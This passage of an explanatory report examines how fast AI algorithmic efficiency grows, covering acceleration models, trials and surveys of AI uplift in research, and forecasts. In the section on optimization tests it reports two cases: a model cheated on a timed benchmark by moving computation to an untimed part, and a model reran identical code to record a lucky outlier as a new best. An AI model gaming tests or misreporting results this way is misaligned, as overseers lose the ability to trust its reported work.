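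*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) shows how much a compute limit could change the conclusion. Its estimates of r include 1.9 for language models and 1.3 for computer vision, which would be enough for acceleration if labour were the only input. But if σ is 1 and compute has a weight of two-thirds, fixed compute cuts the effective r to a third of its value. Tadepalli reports a range of 1.1 to 3.2 for language models, so even the top of that range would fall to barely above 1. This cut applies only if better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need, an assumption that Eth and Davidson dispute.

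Ho and Whitfill therefore want companies to randomize compute budgets and test methods at several scales. These experiments would help more than further estimates of r from the historical data, because research inputs in that data grew a few-fold a year, whereas an AI workforce could grow by orders of magnitude while the supply of chips hardly changed.

### Limits on parallel work

Even with enough compute, a million AI researchers could not do a million times as much useful work as one. The exponent λ in the Jones model accounts for some of these diminishing returns. In online comments, Davidson puts λ at about 0.4 but says there isn't much evidence for any value. At 0.4, ten times as many researchers make research 2.5 times as fast.

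The model still assumes that a tenfold increase in researchers always gives the same 2.5-fold speed-up, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. His example is a robot factory that adds engineers to improve its productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could double its output in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements over several rounds.

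Trammell therefore adds a second input, parallelization technology, which includes anything that helps researchers divide up work and combine the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents. Effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, this technology or the raw supply of researchers and compute.

The outcome after full automation depends on how fast the technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth of the AI workforce, the usual conclusions hold. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

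AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs immediately. Trammell expects this to give a large one-time gain. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore fewer ideas than a thousand people. Trammell doesn't claim that such limits will prevent or even delay an acceleration, and researchers have barely studied how strong they are. To measure them, he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

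Experiments also take time, because some steps can't start until others finish. In the calculation above with r at 2, the 31st doubling of efficiency would take about a day, but according to Chan and colleagues, a single training run can now take three months or more. Developers might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, but nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

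In many of these models, efficiency approaches infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can happen only if the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If each round takes some fixed minimum time, it can't happen, however large the improvements are, though growth could still be very fast. For example, if efficiency A grows according to dA/dt = A · ln A, its growth rate keeps rising but A stays finite at every date.

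Tasks that AI can't do would limit progress in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth model) for the argument that extra inference compute adds less and less to research if human labour doesn't grow with it. In the simplest case, a project consists of steps completed one after another. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% takes as long as before, the project is ten times as fast. Better or cheaper AI can't speed it up further until AI can also do some of the remaining work.

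### A condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a small gain in AI capability currently raises research effort, whatever the reasons, and whether the effect is strong enough to sustain itself. With this approach, they don't have to model each of the limits above.

Their condition follows from the Jones model. In a world where AI helps with research, a 1% rise in efficiency A affects dA/dt in two ways. The direct effect is a change of (1 − β)%, since further improvements get harder to find. There is also an indirect effect, because higher efficiency makes AI more capable and more capable AI raises research effort. If u is the elasticity of research effort to capability and v is the elasticity of capability to efficiency, the indirect effect is a rise of λ · u · v per cent. The growth rate of A rises if dA/dt grows by more than A does:

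(1 − β) + λ · u · v > 1

Moving the first term to the other side and dividing by β gives

r · u · v > 1

In Eth and Davidson's scenario, full automation makes research effort grow in proportion to efficiency, so u · v is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. Davidson thinks doubling algorithmic efficiency would produce about two doublings of AI labour, partly because better algorithms also make models cheaper to run. That would make u · v about 2, and the condition would become roughly r > 0.5.

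For today's AI, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, so u is the proportional rise in research effort per ECI point. They estimate v at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at 1, u has to exceed 1/6.5, meaning each point must raise research effort by more than about 15%. At that threshold, doubling efficiency would roughly double research effort, just enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding improvements.

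Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this standard, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any uplift in engineering work, but more recently Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4x in a company survey. Spreading this uplift over the 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half. The product of the three terms is 0.56, well below 1.

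The required gain per point changes a lot with r.

| r | Basis | Required rise in research effort per ECI point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | MIT retraining experiments | 22% |
| 1 | 3x a year, as in the main calculation | 15% |
| 1.5 | slower growth in research staff | 10% |
| 2.1 | Ho's best guess of 10x a year | 7% |

A rate of 9% a point would already meet the threshold in the last row. But Cunningham and colleagues consider the 4x figure very likely too high, and it measures staff productivity rather than total research effort. If labour makes up a third of research effort, quadrupling its productivity multiplies the total by only 1.6, or 3% a point, which is below every threshold in the table.

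The response of research effort to capability, u, is the weakest input, because the only evidence for it is uplift figures collected for other purposes. The survey also accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If the whole 4x gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 17% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think u has been rising and don't rule out that AI will meet the condition soon.

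They describe another way to estimate u. An AI workforce becomes more productive when its copies become more capable or more numerous. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference compute imply that one ECI point raises productivity as much as having about 15% to 30% more copies. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes to inference compute for research gives u. Even at 30%, that share would have to be at least half for u to reach 15%. The share isn't public, but at OpenAI it was probably tiny until early 2026.

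The value of v is also less certain than it looks, although Cunningham and colleagues consider it the best measured of the inputs. The estimate comes from the relationship between ECI scores and training compute, so using it for algorithmic efficiency assumes that a better algorithm helps as much as an equal increase in compute. The MIT results on scale-dependence cast doubt on that assumption.

The older ECI trend is hard to reconcile with 6.5. If compute for record-setting models grew 5x a year before September 2024, that growth alone should have added about 10 points a year, but the best score rose by only 6 a year. A lower v would raise the threshold for u and make self-sustaining acceleration harder to reach.

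Even if AI met the condition, the acceleration might be narrow. The formula requires only the capabilities that help with AI research, such as programming and optimization, where computers can check results quickly. Skills that depend on scarce data or slow feedback from the real world could improve at their old pace while algorithmic progress accelerated.

### Cheaper AI labour and a wider range of tasks

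The calculation above reduces all AI progress to one capability score. Tadepalli objects to a similar simplification in the standard Jones model, which assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Under that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. Efficiency also includes doing the same task better. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if both improve fast enough, and rapid progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

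If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant but people still have to do the remaining tasks. When AI can do a share α of all tasks, research effort can't exceed the human-only level by more than a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If AI can do 90% of tasks, the limit is 10x when σ is 0, as in the example with fixed steps. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, it is about 370x, because cheap AI work can partly make up for a shortage of human work.

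If AI improves only in capability, there isn't enough AI labour for all the new tasks it can do. In the example at the start, the company had 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. Even if AI suddenly learned to do every task, total research effort could not exceed the work of 2,000 people until AI became cheaper to run or the company bought more chips.

Each of the two conditions has its own version of r. For efficiency, r is the growth rate of inference efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli uses 0.92 and 0.86 log points a year for these rates, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

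The capability version is harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. Because the model holds compute fixed, he counts only the 46% of time-horizon growth that an earlier study attributed to algorithms. His estimate is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

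These assumptions probably make automation look too easy. The time horizon is the task length at which AI succeeds half the time, and a company would not usually hand over a task that AI fails that often. Real research may also include more very long tasks than METR's tests do. But changing only the distribution of task lengths, to the least favourable one in Tadepalli's range, still gives a capability figure of about 1.4. In his simulations, efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of cases, and both conditions held in 49%.

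The efficiency condition is therefore the more important one, and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 only narrowly meets it. That estimate measures the growth of research effort by staff alone. If compute counts as well and effort grew 3x a year, as in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, the figure falls to 0.84 and acceleration doesn't sustain itself.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute and never reaches full automation. It treats better-than-human judgement about which ideas to pursue only as higher efficiency on that task, so it may miss acceleration from superhuman research skill. Leaving out experiment compute could instead make the model overstate acceleration, because both conditions are harder to meet if experiments need compute that better algorithms can't save.

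## What has been measured of AI's contribution to AI research

The weakest input in Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is the effect of AI on research effort, for which they had to rely on one company's staff survey. There are several other kinds of evidence on this effect. Randomized trials are the most reliable, but they cover ordinary programming rather than AI research. Evidence from inside AI companies is more relevant, but outsiders can't check most of it.

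### Randomized trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 programmers from large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When allowed to use AI, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025.

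In one study, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40%.

Earlier studies had mostly found productivity gains. Some used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server, which probably resembles a lot of code in the models' training data. Others counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, and found increases of 14% to 51%. AI can raise these counts by making code longer or by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining each task before randomly assigning whether AI could be used on it.

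The researchers examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the programmers already knew the code very well. A researcher writing a short program for a new experiment could easily have benefited more from the same tools. The gap between how fast the programmers thought they had worked and how fast they had actually worked is more relevant here than the slowdown itself, because most of the evidence from AI companies consists of people's beliefs about their own productivity.

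METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, from the first trial | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, newly recruited | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

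An 18% saving is a speed-up of about 1.2x. Both of the later intervals include no effect, and METR considers the results unreliable because the study missed the people and tasks that stood to gain the most from AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

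The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the trial's estimates. METR thinks AI helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. The time records are also doubtful, because programmers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

This design will work less well as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, or assigning each person to use AI on all of their tasks or none of them. The second option would stop people from holding back tasks, but would probably make recruitment even harder.

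### Why survey answers run high

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer their current tasks would take without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful their work has become to themselves, their team or their managers. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how the question was worded.

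The speed-up from AI and the gain in value can differ a lot. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour instead of ten. That is a tenfold speed-up. But without AI the researcher would never have spent ten hours on the chart, so the gain in value is much smaller. Value is the better measure for algorithmic progress, because progress depends on what the extra work achieves.

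Even the value answers are probably too high. Respondents put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3x, close to the 1.25x speed-up (a 20% time saving) that programmers in the first trial believed they had at about that time. Those programmers had actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated the effect of AI by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's March 2026 median of 2x by 1.5 would leave 1.3x. The two groups did different work, and the error may have changed since, so this calculation can't correct the survey, but it suggests that a reported doubling could be a much smaller gain.

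METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed a gain of at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only one seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought that person had become faster rather than more valuable. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may not represent technical workers in general.

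The 4x figure comes from the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of around 4x. METR describes the survey as a 130-person poll on the company's chat system, and suspects that people answered such questions by thinking about the tasks they now do with AI. If so, the 4x should be compared with the 3x for speed in METR's own survey rather than the 1.4x to 2x for value.

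Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also points out that, taken literally, the 4x figure would mean Anthropic gains as much from AI as it would if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour. It is unclear whether Anthropic believes this. The system card says the figure is consistent with the company's experience of the model, but does not say that the true gain is 4x.

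METR recommends that companies ask managers, or staff who study productivity, about value instead of speed. These people may be less likely to confuse enjoyable or impressive work with useful work.

### What eight times as much code implies

Records of what people produced don't depend on memory. Anthropic reported that its contributors each added about eight times as many lines of code a day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. The ratio was 2.5 at the end of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026, so most of the increase is very recent.

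Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research this represents, noting that some colleagues disagree with him. In his simplest model, research output depends on coding and on everything else researchers do, such as thinking and planning experiments. If AI helps only with coding, then

U = M^s

where U is the researcher's uplift, M is the increase in code output and s is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. With an M of 8 and an s of one half, U is 2.8.

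Kwa then varied σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, and the answer hardly changed.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If coding can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less time on it as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code then requires a very large speed-up per hour, which frees a lot of time for other work. If coding can easily replace other work, researchers spend most of their time on it, and a modest speed-up is enough to produce that much code. The two effects nearly cancel when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, so the stability of the result is partly a coincidence.

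The result is much more sensitive to s, the share of their time that researchers used to spend on coding. Kwa set s at one half after asking colleagues what seemed reasonable. The same formula gives 1.9x if s is 30% and 4.3x if it is 70%.

The lines of code may also be worth less than before. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In the early-2025 trial, programmers added roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines to a task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with a middle value of 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4x and the uplift to around 2x.

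Researchers may also write code that nobody needs. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete redesign of a project's statistics for a single check. His model assumes that researchers divide their time to help their research most, so it overestimates the uplift if they write code because AI makes it easy or fun.

This assumption also affects what the eightfold increase implies about bottlenecks. If coding took half of researchers' time and they needed it in fixed proportion to other work, they could use at most twice as much code, however fast they wrote it. Kwa concludes that the proportion is not fixed. But if much of the new code is useless, the other work could still be a tight bottleneck, and extra code would accumulate without speeding up research. Deciding between these explanations would require data on how Anthropic's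 researchers spend their time and how much of the new code they use.

Kwa's own estimate is an uplift of about 2.5x from coding agents alone. It would be higher if AI also helped with other work. For example, a 1.3x speed-up on everything except coding would raise his basic figure from 2.8x to 3.2x.

OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for internal coding is weaker evidence about research output. It measures how much the company uses AI, and some of that use could be wasteful. OpenAI presumably finds it worthwhile, since the same chips could run experiments.

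### Optimization tests and research judgement

Benchmarks show what AI can do by itself. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model has to speed up the training of a language model. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved an average speed-up of 16.5x, Opus 4.6 achieved 34x and Mythos Preview 52x. Anthropic considers a speed-up of 4x equivalent to four to eight hours of human work.

These numbers depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so they can't be rates of algorithmic progress. Opus 4.8 improved the heavily optimized code of the NanoGPT speedrun by only about 1.5%. Mythos Preview also found a way to cheat on Anthropic's test by moving the computation to an untimed part of the program. Anthropic excluded the attempts that its checks flagged.

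A harder test used an unpublished machine-learning problem. An early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights behind the solution, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test those four. The model had little time for experiments and might have done better with more. But the problem was well defined and gave quick feedback, which makes it easier to automate than most AI research. The researchers who had developed the problem found that the model judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

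One of the failures in the system card would be especially harmful in efficiency research. After optimizing a program, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code in search of a lucky measurement. Its notes give a typical time of 7.58 microseconds, yet it recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. The 1.4% difference is about as large as the real improvements that agents found in the speedrun. Without careful checks, a company that runs thousands of such experiments could record many false improvements.

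Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They also cite a study in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's. Another study they cite describes four attempts at fully autonomous research and found weaknesses in both the choice of ideas and their execution. A good proposal is therefore weak evidence that AI could complete the project.

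Anthropic also asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspects that fewer would have given these answers after discussing the question. Its reported weaknesses included managing vague week-long tasks, checking results and judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

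### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

Under its safety policy, Anthropic assesses whether AI assistance has let the company make two years of progress in one. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic concluded that it had not, and that the gains were mostly in engineering rather than research judgement.

On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models' rate of improvement rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the new trend is taken to begin. The upper part of that range is well above a doubling, so the conclusion depends on what caused the change.

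Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and they said AI had not helped them much. This is the most direct evidence against a doubling caused by AI, but Anthropic has shared further details only with outside reviewers. It also followed up several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than people first thought, and in some cases the model had carried out a person's idea.

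Earlier, weaker models helped to build Mythos Preview, so the faster trend also does not measure what Mythos Preview itself adds to research, which can appear only in its successors.

Finally, Anthropic argues that a 4x productivity gain speeds up progress by much less than 4x, because promising ideas still need compute for testing. It estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. If the pace is proportional to the productivity gain raised to a fixed power, this estimate implies a power of about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is about 2.

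Others believe researchers' productivity matters much more. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that raises labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. The table also includes a power of one third for labour, its share of development costs in the earlier estimate.

| Power | Pace if uplift is 2.5x | Pace if uplift is 4x | Uplift needed to double the pace |
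| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.19 (implied by Anthropic) | 1.2x | 1.3x | 40x |
| 0.33 (labour's share of costs) | 1.4x | 1.6x | 8x |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 1.7x | 2.1x | 3.5x |

If the staff survey and Greenblatt's formula are both right, AI had already doubled the pace by the time Mythos Preview came out. Anthropic's lower power is also plausible, since a labour share of one third and a λ of 0.5 give a power of about 0.17 in the Jones model. But Anthropic has not published the calculation behind its estimate, and no public data show which power is right.

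In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its next model, Mythos 5, was well below its human engineers in AI research and development, and that its abilities were in line with the expected trend. METR's tests were consistent with that view. But a model can speed up research without matching the engineers, so this assessment doesn't show how much faster Anthropic's research has become.

### Measurements that would connect uplift to efficiency

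None of the evidence so far measures the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 things to track, including this rate. Companies know how much compute they used, so they could measure it far more accurately than outsiders can. Ideally, they would report training and inference efficiency separately.

An increase in that rate would not prove that AI caused it. Chan and colleagues note that better data or larger training runs could also be the cause. A company could rule out larger runs as the cause by retraining old and new recipes at several fixed sizes, as the MIT team did for older methods. It would also have to know how much its research effort grew for reasons other than AI.

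Several of the other proposed measures would help with that, including the number of researchers and how compute is divided between experiments, final training runs, internal use of AI and service to customers. Another is the capital share, which is spending on compute as a percentage of all research and development spending. A rising capital share could mean that AI is doing more of the research, but it could also mean that training runs have become larger or chips more expensive. Data on how compute is divided would help to distinguish between these explanations. With all of this data, a company could estimate how fast efficiency would have grown without AI's help and compare that with the actual rate.

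Public estimates are too imprecise for this comparison. If efficiency is growing 3x a year when AI suddenly doubles research effort, and λ is 0.5, growth jumps to about 4.7x a year and then gradually slows. Both rates are within the *International AI Safety Report*'s range of 2x to 6x, so even a doubling of research effort might not be visible in public estimates.

Trials inside companies could show an effect sooner. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues want a trial that measures the gain from a more capable model. A company could, for example, randomly give some teams its newest model and others the previous one. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the trial would avoid much of the recruitment problem in METR's second trial. The result would also be closer to what Cunningham and colleagues' condition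 requires, a gain of about 15% in research effort per ECI point. To measure that gain, the trial would have to track research results rather than lines of code or hours saved, and give teams realistic limits on compute.

Measures of automation can still mislead if one task holds back all the others. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that automates nearly everything except setting the direction of research. Its measured automation would be high, but its research might hardly speed up. If AI then learned to set the direction too, progress could accelerate sharply with almost no change in the measures.

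Companies would collect most of this data, and they have reasons both to overstate and to understate it. A high figure helps sell AI agents but could attract regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organizations run the surveys using a common method, and that companies report sensitive figures, such as their use of compute, to governments in confidence or as industry totals.

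## Forecasts of the rate and why they are hard to make

Few people have published a forecast of algorithmic efficiency itself. Most AI forecasts give a date by which AI will reach some level of ability, and the growth rate of efficiency is one of the assumptions behind that date.

### The chance of a threefold acceleration

The closest thing to a direct forecast is a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were 8 experts in AI research or AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", who have an excellent record on general forecasting questions. They estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

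The question covers effective compute, so larger training runs count as well as better algorithms. Both groups thought that a sharp acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and that post-training was the most likely source of rapid gains.

This makes the threshold much higher for algorithms than "three times as fast" suggests. If training compute grew 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x a year from 2018 to 2024, effective compute grew 15x a year, or about 11 million-fold in six years. Matching that in two years would require growth of about 3,400x a year. If training compute still grew 5x a year, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 675x a year, more than ten times the 50x at the top of Ho's 80% interval for the present rate. An answer of 20% is therefore little evidence about the chance of more modest changes, such as a rise from 3x to 10x a year.

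The forecasters also estimated the probability assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The medians were then 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the gap between the groups. Success on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks, would have changed their estimates much less, because many already expected it by 2027.

METR describes the results as only suggestive. The panel was tiny, participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, and some seem to have understood the terms differently. It would also be hard to tell whether the event had happened, because its definition relies on a hypothetical panel of experts comparing the economic value of old and new models. If someone used the ECI as a proxy for effective compute, its growth rising from 6 to 14 points a year would already be a 2.3-fold acceleration, but there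 are reasons, given in earlier sections, to doubt that conversion.

### A fixed trend

The simplest way to forecast the rate is to assume it won't change. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did this in his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He assumed that algorithmic efficiency would keep growing about 3.2x (half an order of magnitude) a year, and that training compute would grow at about the same rate. From 2023 to 2027, each would rise about 100-fold, and effective compute would rise about 10,000-fold. He expected much faster growth once AI could automate AI research.

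The result of a forecast like this depends almost entirely on the starting rate. Growth of a quarter of an order of magnitude a year would give 10x after four years instead of 100x, and a full order of magnitude a year would give 10,000x. The projected rate also doesn't depend on events, so it would be the same even if companies stopped hiring researchers or buying chips.

### Progress that research spending produces

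*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy by Epoch AI, makes the rate depend on research spending. Its equation is the Jones model with a ceiling added:

growth rate of S = θ · I^λ · S^(−φ) · (ln S_max − ln S) / ln S_max

Here S is algorithmic efficiency relative to the start of 2025, I is yearly spending on software research, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ has the same role as β did earlier. The last factor starts at 1 and falls to zero as efficiency approaches its highest possible level, S_max.

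By default, efficiency initially grows by 0.7 log points a year, or about 2x. The default λ of 0.14 and φ of 0.32 give returns to research of 0.44. This is lower than the r of about 1 calculated earlier, partly because these are returns to spending rather than to researchers. The modellers took a λ of about 0.4 for human labour from the chess program Stockfish and multiplied it by 0.35 to convert from labour to spending. With these values, if research spending tripled every year, efficiency would eventually grow only about 1.6x a year, even without a ceiling.

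In the model, a hypothetical planner divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and other investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. Users therefore don't have to guess how fast spending will grow. If automation looks profitable, the planner spends more on research, and efficiency grows faster.

The ceiling on efficiency has a large effect on forecasts several years ahead. The default ceiling is 10,000 times the efficiency of early 2025 in the paper's table, but 100,000 times in the accompanying text. If the growth rate would otherwise stay at 0.7 log points a year, efficiency rises about 1,100-fold in ten years with no ceiling, 190-fold with the higher ceiling and 135-fold with the lower one. Users can set the ceiling anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times the early 2025 level.

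Epoch AI calls this input, the ceiling on efficiency gains, highly speculative. One of its arguments compares the best image-recognition model with a theoretical minimum, which suggests room for ten orders of magnitude of improvement. Another compares training compute with the computation a human brain performs in 30 years, which suggests room for about twelve. A third is that efficiency has grown by roughly four orders of magnitude since 2014 and could plausibly do so again. The defaults are close to this last figure, which is the most cautious. A ceiling ten orders of magnitude above current efficiency would hardly affect a forecast for 2030.

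### Progress that AI research speeds up

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, includes AI's contribution to research in its model. The model multiplies experiment throughput, which depends on coding labour and experiment compute, by research taste, which is the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The result is research effort. More effort raises algorithmic efficiency, which raises effective compute. AI systems can then do more of the coding and, later, choose more of the research directions and experiments.

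The most important milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Before this milestone, the forecast depends mainly on how much effective compute is needed to reach it. Afterwards, coding matters less and less because compute for experiments is scarce. The pace then depends on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows, compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, progress accelerates without any extra compute, which is a version of the self-sustaining condition discussed earlier.

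There is little evidence on research taste, and the modellers' own median estimates of how fast it improves differ by about 30%. That rate largely determines what happens after the milestone, so the forecast is much less reliable for later years than for earlier ones.

AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily on the structure of its model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the expected date of full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model had, mostly because it treated AI's effect on research speed differently, rather than because of new data. Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded from new data that METR's time horizon was doubling every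 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

A later 2026 update by the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when the milestone will arrive, one based on the leading AI company's revenue and the other on coding uplift. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

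Uncertainty about present uplift makes the forecast uncertain too. If uplift is 1.3x, as the earlier correction for overestimation suggested, the same calculation gives 30 months. If it is 1.04x, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the calculation gives 44 months. The doubling time is also doubtful, because it comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. I would give this agreement less weight than he does. The same few people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. All three methods also feed into the same model of how research produces efficiency, so an error in that model would affect every result.

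The update also made the model simulate the leading AI's training run, so a better algorithm has no effect on research until the company has trained an AI with it. This slows the fastest scenarios.

### An earlier forecast that assumed slow progress

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when training AI with transformative effects on the world would become affordable. She estimated the compute required from comparisons with the human brain, and her median date was 2050. She assumed that algorithmic progress would halve the required compute every two to three years, which amounts to a gain of 10x to 32x over ten years. Ho and colleagues later found a halving time of 8.4 months, which amounts to about 20,000x over the same period.

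An error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress shifts a forecast date more when compute grows slowly. Suppose a system needs a million times today's effective compute. If training compute grows 3x a year, replacing a halving time of two and a half years with one of 8.4 months shortens the wait from 10 years to about 6.6. If compute grows only 1.5x a year, the same change shortens it from 20 years to 10.

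A later model by Tom Davidson suggests how large the effect is in practice. It sets the compute requirement in the same way as Cotra's report but adds the automation of AI research. It originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updating it with newer data moves the median about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in compute accounts for part of that shift, so the algorithmic assumption alone accounts for less than ten years.

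### Measuring a moving target

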